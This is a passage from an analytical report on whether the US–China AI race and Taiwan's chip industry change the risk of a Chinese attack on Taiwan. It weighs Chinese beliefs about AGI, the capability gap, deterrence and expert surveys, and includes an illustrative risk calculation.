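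Fearon's argument gives Beijing a strong reason not to panic about its survival, but it is less comforting about Taiwan. He accepts that AGI could help a country take or hold territory that matters less to a nuclear power than its own survival, and he guesses that it would favour defenders, because attackers have to move in the open. A Chinese leader could agree with all of this and still conclude that China was safe but that Taiwan would soon be too well defended to take. That would be a reason to attack early that had nothing to do with chip plants and did not depend on slowing American AI.

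AI could therefore give Beijing a deadline for acting on Taiwan just by shifting the military balance. None of the public Chinese statements described so far makes this argument, and the PLA's plans assume that AI will help it. Beijing may also feel less pressure to act early if it thinks that it cares more about Taiwan than Washington does and would accept more risk even with weaker forces.

Mueller argues that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than how fast it is approaching. Miles Brundage, another contributor, warns that a government that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to fail could feel an "imperative to strike first". Fearon's reasoning would then help little unless someone in Beijing shared it.

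### Do Chinese leaders think AI will decide the balance of power?

China's leaders certainly think AI is important, as their plans for the PLA and their goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 show. According to Domino Theory, Xi was condemning US chip controls as suppression two years before Chinese companies openly admitted to chip shortages. But the case for a preventive war depends on the stronger belief that the first country to reach some level of AI will gain a permanent advantage.

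Chinese policy gives little sign of that belief. The government's 2025 "AI+" initiative mainly promotes the adoption of AI in manufacturing, robotics and other priority sectors. Domino Theory notes that China makes more goods than the next four manufacturing countries combined, so it could gain a great deal from models some months behind the best. A government could pursue this policy and still think AI will decide which country is stronger. It would then expect the contest to be won in factories over many years, with no obvious moment for a preventive attack.

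Xi's call at Shenzhen for cooperation on AI safety doesn't suggest that he sees AI as a winner-takes-all race either. But it was a diplomatic statement, and a leader worried about losing might make the same call in the hope of slowing the Americans down.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reports that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that superintelligence will come from making language models larger, the route American companies have chosen. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick write that Chinese researchers are also trying other approaches, including some modelled on the brain. For now, this scepticism lowers the risk that Beijing will act sooner, but if the American approach worked, Beijing might discover late that it had backed the wrong one.

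Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks US-associated actors have "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance. Much of the lobbying around this story comes from technology companies that gain from it.

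Beijing's public statements may not reveal what it believes, because it would have good reason to play down a race that it was losing or running in secret. Rendall and colleagues also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Patell and Guest note that some actors outside the United States want to build AI that outperforms humans at most or all mental work. But a company's ambitions may differ from its government's beliefs, and the government would decide whether to attack Taiwan.

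Repeating the American story could also make it come true. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the aggressive American approach to Chinese AI risks causing a conflict, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if everyone insists that a race is under way. This could happen even if Chinese leaders don't trust American companies' claims, as long as they think Washington believes them.

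Beijing would not be much reassured by the fact that private companies build most American AI, either. After Google's DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked its abilities to American state power, according to work that Patell and Guest quote. Mueller raises the opposite possibility, that Beijing might doubt whether Washington could control and use an AGI owned by a private laboratory.

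### Is China falling behind for good?

The best Chinese models are close behind the best American ones that the public can use. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared benchmark scores on 3 December 2026. He put China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model that anyone can download and run, about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, the research group Epoch AI reported a larger gap of six to seven months in cyber capabilities, which have military uses, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026).

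Both figures only approximate the gap between the two countries. American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies may too. A model can also do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use. But Powers-Riggs and Bresnick put the gap at a few months in August 2025, and it was still only months at the end of 2026. A leader looking at those numbers would have little reason to think that China had lost the AI race for good.

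The gap in compute looks far worse for China. The head of Huawei's cloud business admitted in 2024 that China had limited computing power, and the chief executive of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, has called the shortage of advanced chips his company's biggest challenge. So far, though, Chinese laboratories have kept up by training models more cheaply and by learning from American ones. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek of getting around restrictions to collect the outputs of OpenAI's models on a large scale. Training a new model on such outputs is called distillation. Domino Theory reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation against three Chinese companies 12 days later.

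Beijing would have less to fear from an American AI lead that it could copy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND and Perry World House collection, expect the major powers to reach important AI milestones at nearly the same time. They add that uncertainty about how long any lead would last should discourage drastic action. Patell and Guest similarly argue that Beijing might accept an American advantage if it expected to catch up later or to gain an advantage outside AI.

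Beijing's treatment of American chips suggests that it is not desperate. In 2025 Chinese regulators pressed companies not to buy Nvidia's H20. That November they banned American AI chips from state-funded data centres and stopped ByteDance, TikTok's owner, from buying from Nvidia. Chinese commentators called such chips "sugar-coated bullets", a Mao-era phrase for tempting offers that weaken whoever accepts them. Domino Theory argues that Beijing was bargaining for better chips, and the later American decision on the H200 suggests that this may have worked. But even as a bargaining tactic, turning away compute would be a strange risk for a government that feared permanent defeat within a few years.

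The main reason to worry is that a gap can stay the same in months while growing in ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that the error OpenAI's base models make in predicting unseen text had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. At that pace, three months of progress would equal about 21 months at the old rate. The calculation covers one measure at one American company, so it can't be applied directly to China's position, but it shows why being three months behind might worry Beijing more in 2027 than it did in 2024.

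### Would an attack work, and is there anything cheaper?

It is hard to argue that attacking Taiwan would stop China from falling behind. An attack would slow the growth of American compute without reversing it, and it would hurt the companies that China learns from. Mueller suggests that Beijing may prefer to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans find out what works and then using it better than they do. In that case, stopping American progress would be counterproductive, and stealing American advances would make more sense.

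An attack would also be hard to time. If AI systems began improving themselves very quickly, much of the improvement might come from better software running on chips that American companies already owned, so an attack made after the danger had become obvious could be too late to matter. To attack earlier, Chinese leaders would have to start a war based on a forecast that many of them doubt.

Beijing also has many options less drastic than war. Its companies can distil American models, buy the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, smuggle others and build their own. The government can restrict rare earth exports to put pressure on Washington, as it did in 2025, although Powers-Riggs and Bresnick expect that leverage to shrink over time. None of these would close the whole gap in compute, but they don't have to for Beijing to prefer them to war.

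Even if Beijing decided to damage TSMC, it might not need to use force openly. Domino Theory warns that AI-assisted hackers could disrupt production at the plants, which might slow American AI without the political consequences of bombing them. Mueller considers such limited attacks harder to deter than a major war, because the attacker may hope to stay hidden and the victim may hesitate to retaliate. He also thinks a small attack can grow into a large one. Fear of losing the AI race therefore seems more likely to lead first to sabotage or theft than to a blockade or invasion.

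AI has done little to make the risk of war with the United States more acceptable to Beijing. Such a war could cost China a large share of its economy and might become nuclear. Chinese leaders might accept that danger to prevent Taiwan's formal independence, but accepting it for a better position in AI would require much more confidence in the technology and in their own plan than the public record suggests they have.

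### What could change Beijing's mind

Chinese leaders gained more reason to take American AI seriously in late 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reported that the company's agents completed about 46 percent of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. These results are still well short of AI that improves itself without people, but Rendall and colleagues think this sort of progress could make a rival consider extreme measures.

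A joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI on 5 December may have made a stronger impression. The companies announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and said they had told the US government first. They described no immediate threat to the public. To Beijing, though, this must look like an American security advantage that came directly from AI. One such discovery does not show that AI will decide the balance of power, but a few more might convince people who had thought the idea absurd.

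Such advances bear mainly on whether AI is decisive and whether China can keep up. They don't make an attack on Taiwan a better solution, and they may make it a worse one, since faster progress leaves less time for a chip shortage to take effect. Separately, Washington moved in November against Chinese companies' use of rented American chips, and American laboratories want to stop distillation of their models. If these efforts succeeded while American models pulled years ahead, Beijing would have fewer peaceful ways to catch up.

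If Beijing came to fear permanent defeat in AI, the warning signs would probably appear in its AI policy before they appeared around Taiwan. It would be likely to buy every foreign chip it could get, move its best laboratories under state control and put far more money into the largest models. At the end of 2025, however, it was still telling Chinese companies to do without Nvidia chips.

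## How much could US AI policy change the risk of war?

US AI policy could affect the risk of war even if the AI race matters little to Beijing's view of Taiwan. Sherry Hsiao, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that the race has changed Taiwan's importance less for Beijing than for Washington, but also expects American policymakers to find it increasingly hard to keep the AI competition separate from the Taiwan Strait.

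AI could affect Beijing's decisions by changing how it expects the United States to respond. Even a Chinese leader who thought AI was overrated would have to estimate whether the Americans would fight for Taiwan, and how hard. That could depend on how badly Americans think they need the island for AI.

Beijing seems to care about the American response. US intelligence agencies include it among the factors Chinese leaders would weigh before using force. In May 2026, the Economist Intelligence Unit called likely American intervention "the biggest deterrent" to an invasion, in a forecast collected in Improve the News' *Will there be a cross-strait Taiwan military crisis*. When CSIS polled 64 experts in August and September 2022, all said Beijing expected the United States to send troops if China invaded without provocation. They disagreed about how much Beijing thought Washington would sacrifice.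 About 30 percent said Beijing expected the United States to avoid significant sacrifices, and 66 percent said Beijing expected it to accept substantial ones while trying to keep the war within the region. A larger American stake in Taiwan's chips could change how much Beijing thinks Washington would sacrifice, even if Beijing already expects some intervention.

### Would a larger American stake deter Beijing?

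A country's threat to fight for Taiwan is more believable when it has a lot at stake there. The Lowy Institute's *Chips made Taiwan indispensable, AI can make it unstoppable* argues that a bigger role for Taiwan in AI would make coercing the island riskier, partly by encouraging other countries to defend it. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* says that chips give the United States a strong interest in Taiwan's security. It predicts that Pax Silica, an American-led agreement on secure chip supply chains, will strengthen that link.

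Taiwan's government is making this case in Washington. In November 2026 its foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the United States needs Taiwan to win the AI race. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that a State Department spokesperson responded by praising Taiwan's technology and welcoming TSMC's American investment, but the remarks it quotes include no promise to defend the island.

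An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) calls the silicon shield a myth. It argues that Taiwan has been a chipmaking power for two decades at most, while Washington has wanted to keep the island out of Communist hands since 1945. That date is too early, because Truman stepped in only in 1950, but the American interest is certainly older than the chips. Washington can therefore have a reason to defend Taiwan without chips, though chips could still make it willing to accept heavier losses.

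The larger stake could also make Beijing more suspicious. To deter an attack, Washington has to convince Beijing both that it would fight if China attacked and that it would not use China's restraint to make Taiwan's separation permanent. Lin, Hart and colleagues (2024) asked 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts what mix of threats and assurances would work best. Most in both groups chose three parts threat to one part assurance.

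US dependence on Taiwan's chips makes the American threat to defend Taiwan more believable, but it weakens the assurance that Washington would accept peaceful unification. Benard and Feith argued in a May Wall Street Journal article for keeping Taiwan's chip industry out of China's control. Their argument would apply equally if Taiwan's voters agreed to unification. A Chinese official who took it as American policy could reasonably conclude that Washington would never accept even peaceful unification, and that waiting for it was pointless.

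A 2022 CSIS survey of 64 experts gives some idea of how Beijing might react. CSIS asked them what China would do if Washington ended strategic ambiguity and promised to defend Taiwan. Sixty-four percent expected Beijing to provoke a crisis, but none expected an immediate invasion. Only two thought the promise would deter an attack. CSIS explains that Beijing already assumed the US would intervene, so a promise would add little deterrence but would look like support for independence. A US economic interest in Taiwan's chips is much less provocative than a formal promise, so Beijing should react less strongly to it.

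### Has the AI boom made Beijing expect more American help for Taiwan?

By the end of 2025, experts thought Beijing had become less sure of American intervention. *Surveying the Experts* (Lin, Hart and colleagues, 2026) polled 79 former US officials and China specialists from 1 to 18 December 2025. Sixty-eight percent agreed that Beijing saw the United States as less committed to Taiwan than a year earlier. Seventy-seven percent thought Beijing expected Washington to make at least minor concessions on its Taiwan policy.

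American AI companies needed TSMC more during that year. If this need were the main factor in Beijing's estimate of American commitment, the experts should have reported a rise in that estimate. Lin and colleagues point to other signals from Washington. The Trump administration had cancelled a meeting with Taiwan's defence minister, reportedly refused President Lai a stopover in New York and reportedly rejected a $400 million military aid package, though it later approved a record arms sale.

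This suggests that a president's treatment of Taiwan affects Beijing's estimate more than the chip trade does. The evidence is indirect, since it consists of American guesses about Chinese beliefs. Beijing's estimate might also have fallen further without the AI boom. But a US government that wanted to look more committed would probably achieve more by delivering weapons than by talking about data centres.

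### What would production in Arizona change?

TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States, according to US Commerce Department figures reported by China Money Network. If American companies could get most of their chips from Arizona, they would lose less in a war over Taiwan, and Washington would have one less reason to fight. Ketagalan Media's *Rethinking Taiwan's Silicon Shield in an Era of Managed Diffusion* (2026) predicts that the protection Taiwan gets from its chip industry will last for the rest of this decade, because Taiwan is keeping its technological lead. It raises concerns about the years after that, if American governments keep pushing to bring advanced production home and the lead shrinks.

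Once the Arizona plants are running, the United States will depend less on chips from Taiwan. A Chinese leader who mainly wanted to damage American AI would therefore have a reason to attack before then, while one who mainly wanted Taiwan would do better to wait until the United States had less at stake there. If Beijing wants the island with or without its chips, as Hsiao argues, the reason to wait should be stronger, and moving production to Arizona would make war slightly less likely in the next few years and slightly more likely in the 2030s.

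Lyle Goldstein worries about the opposite effect. In November 2026 he wrote that TSMC's investment may come to look like "a large bribe" meant to make Washington feel that it has to protect Taiwan. Although a plant in Arizona would be safe from Chinese missiles, the investment could still have this effect through politics. TSMC's American plants rely on the parent company in Taiwan, and members of Congress tend to look after large employers. In a survey discussed below, almost two-thirds of experts expected Congress to put high or very high pressure on the president to intervene if China invaded.

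### Should the United States fight for chips?

Goldstein calls the factory-building in Arizona good news, but he argues that guarding TSMC's plants in Taiwan can't justify going to war. China has nuclear weapons, would be fighting close to home and cares intensely about the outcome, whereas he considers the US interests at stake secondary for most Americans. Defense Priorities' earlier paper similarly argued that a war between the two powers would do far more harm than any chip shortage, and that Washington should ease tensions while it finds other suppliers. It also warned that a further American military build-up could persuade Beijing to attack before its prospects got worse.

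Goldstein's argument is convincing on chips alone, because a war to save the plants would probably shut them down. People who favour defending Taiwan for other reasons, such as its democracy or the American position in Asia, can accept that argument without changing their view of the war.

His advice could also change what Beijing expects. If Beijing had been counting chips among the reasons the United States might intervene, an announcement from Washington that it would never fight for them would make an attack look a little safer. War over Taiwan might then become more likely, even though the United States would be less likely to fight in one.

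### An illustrative calculation

The size of these effects depends on how much of the risk each one touches. For a policy that works by changing Beijing's fears or hopes about AI, the change in the yearly risk of war is

r × s × c,

where r is the yearly risk, s is the share of that risk that runs through decisions AI could tip, and c is the proportion by which the policy changes that share.

Suppose, for illustration, that the yearly risk of war is 2 percent and that a tenth of it, or 0.2 percentage points, depends on decisions that AI competition could change. A policy that halved that portion would lower the total risk to 1.9 percent, and one that raised it by half would increase the total to 2.1 percent.

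A policy that changed Beijing's estimate of how likely the US is to intervene would affect the entire 2 percent risk of war. The last two rows of the table are based on the assumption that such a policy changes the total risk by a fifth.

| Invented policy | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.0% | 18.3% |
| Halves the part that AI could tip | 1.9% | 17.5% |
| Raises that part by half | 2.1% | 19.1% |
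| Makes Beijing expect more American resistance | 1.6% | 14.9% |
| Makes Beijing expect less American resistance | 2.4% | 21.6% |

Cutting the whole risk of war by a twentieth would do as much good as halving the part where AI could change Beijing's decision. Chip policy could therefore matter more by changing the American commitment to Taiwan than by changing what Chinese leaders think about AI. This applies mainly to policies that change how much the United States needs Taiwan, such as subsidies for American chip plants. Blocking Nvidia chip sales to China does little to change that need.

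The calculation probably overstates how much policies that affect American commitment could reduce the risk, because Beijing might fight some wars whatever it expected Washington to do. In the 2022 CSIS survey, 77 percent of experts thought China would invade within six months if Taiwan declared independence. If half of the 2 percent risk came from such wars, reducing the other half by a fifth would lower the total only to 1.8 percent.

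### What the calculation leaves out

AI policy could also create a new path to war, which the formula leaves out because it only adjusts part of the existing risk. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that if Washington takes harsher steps to hold back Chinese AI, "a cornered China will hunt for leverage" over the United States, possibly in the Taiwan Strait. Beijing might, for example, harass ships bound for Taiwan to get chip controls lifted, and the confrontation might escalate into a war that neither side had decided on. If this added 0.3 points to the yearly risk, the effect would be three times as large as the changes in the table, which apply only to the tenth of the risk attributed to AI.

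The timing of China's military exercises doesn't suggest that Beijing has used Taiwan this way so far, and for now it has a better tool in rare earth exports. In the December 2025 survey by Lin and colleagues, more than two-thirds of experts said China had used these exports well as a bargaining tool. About half thought China could keep using its dominance in rare earths for up to five more years, and 30 percent thought it could do so for more than ten. The danger that Rhodium Group describes could grow if the United States finds other suppliers before the dispute over AI eases.

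The share of the risk that AI could tip may also change, and a dramatic American breakthrough could raise it well above a tenth.

Another omission is whether the United States would join the war. If the yearly risk of a Chinese attack is 2 percent and the chance of American intervention is 50 percent, the yearly risk of a US–China war is 1 percent. A stronger American commitment might cut the risk of attack to 1.6 percent but raise the chance of intervention to 70 percent. The risk of a US–China war would then be 1.12 percent, slightly higher than before, even though Taiwan would be safer. Such a war could also be far worse than one without the Americans. Lin and colleagues reported that, in the survey of late 2023, 44 percent of the American experts thought China would be willing to use nuclear weapons against American or allied forces, though only 11 percent of the Taiwanese experts agreed.

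The calculation also combines every kind of attack. In that survey, 96 percent of the American experts were moderately or completely confident that the United States would intervene against an invasion, but few expected it to fight over an outlying island. TSMC has no plants on Kinmen, one of those islands, so the company's importance to American AI would hardly change whether Beijing expected the United States to intervene there.

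### What do experts expect?

Expert surveys can't supply the missing numbers because they haven't included AI competition or chips as a possible cause of war. In late 2023, for example, Lin and colleagues asked about Taiwan's elections, a Chinese economic slump and the PLA's 2027 goal. Only 21 percent of the American experts thought a slump would make China more likely to use force, and only 13 percent thought the 2027 goal would affect whether China chose a quarantine, a blockade or an invasion.

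*Will the U.S. go to war over Taiwan?* (Kavanagh 2025) came closest to covering chips. Kavanagh asked 51 American experts to write down the best reason for the United States to fight. Most said it was to preserve American military dominance in Asia, and some mentioned allies or democracy. Kavanagh doesn't report chips as a common answer, but she left people who specialised narrowly in economics or technology out of part of her pool, and they were the most likely to mention chips. The question was also about American motives, not Chinese ones. Almost 80 percent of the experts thought China would gain only low to moderate economic benefits from controlling Taiwan.

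*Preventive Priorities Survey 2026* (Stares, 2025) is the Council on Foreign Relations' yearly survey of possible conflicts. Its Taiwan item describes a severe crisis caused by Chinese military, economic and political pressure, so respondents could not choose a different cause. AI appears only in a separate item about cyberattacks on the United States. Stares says the survey leaves out broad technological trends because their effects are too hard to judge over a year, although he accepts that they "could easily trigger violent conflict".

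The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, asked about both Taiwan and AGI in the survey for *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026). Seventy percent of respondents expected China to try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, and 58 percent expected AGI by 2036. The report presents these as separate findings, so they don't show whether anyone thought one would lead to the other.

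| Survey | Respondents | Main finding on likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, August–September 2022 | 64 experts | Invasion within ten years: 63% possible, 27% unlikely, 8% likely |
| Lin and colleagues, November–December 2023 | 52 American and 35 Taiwanese experts | 67% of Americans and 57% of Taiwanese expected a crisis in 2024 |
| Kavanagh, early 2025 | 51 of 162 experts contacted | About 85% thought an invasion within five years unlikely |
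| Stares, November 2025 | About 620 of 15,000 contacted | Even chance of a severe crisis in 2026 |
| Aylward and colleagues, November–December 2025 | 447 people from 72 countries | 70% expected an attempt to take Taiwan by force within ten years |
| Lin and colleagues, December 2025 | 79 American experts | Risk of a US–China war over the next three years: 41% higher than a year before, 24% lower, 35% unchanged |

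Kavanagh's respondents seem much less worried than the Atlantic Council's, partly because the questions differed. The Atlantic Council asked about ten years rather than five, and about an attempt to take Taiwan by force, which might not be an invasion. The samples also differed, since Kavanagh chose specialists in defence and China, while the Atlantic Council polled people who work on strategy and forecasting in general.

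The Atlantic Council's figure rose from 50 percent to 65 and then 70 percent over three yearly surveys. The AI boom may have contributed to the increase, but so may Chinese exercises, Lai's election and doubts about Trump, which fall in the same years. The Council on Foreign Relations' survey first put Taiwan in its top tier of risks in January 2021, according to the Taipei Times. That was 21 months before the first broad chip controls, so experts had reasons to worry about Taiwan apart from the AI race.

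Individual forecasters in 2026 mostly cited the PLA and Taiwanese politics to explain their views. The Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) predicted in March that China would not attack in 2027 or 2028, because of the military purges and political developments in Taiwan. The analyst Amanda Hsiao said the same month that the purges had in effect ruled out an invasion for at least two years, according to Improve the News. But after the May summit, some of Trump's advisers feared a Chinese move within five years, and one warned that the American chip supply chain would not be ready, according to an Axios report repeated in *Will China Really Invade Taiwan in the Next 5 Years?* (Kapper, 2026). That adviser was describing what the United States would lose and did not say that chips would be Xi's reason for acting.

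The exact probabilities that prediction markets give are hard to use. On 28 April, bettors on Polymarket put the chance of an invasion by 30 June at 2 percent. At a constant rate, that is about 11 percent a year, far above the figure in the calculation. But markets often overprice very unlikely events, because betting against them ties up money for a tiny profit.

A survey could measure the effect of chip policy more directly by asking each expert for two probabilities of war, one if Washington kept its chip controls and one if it lifted them. None of the surveys in the table reports such a comparison.
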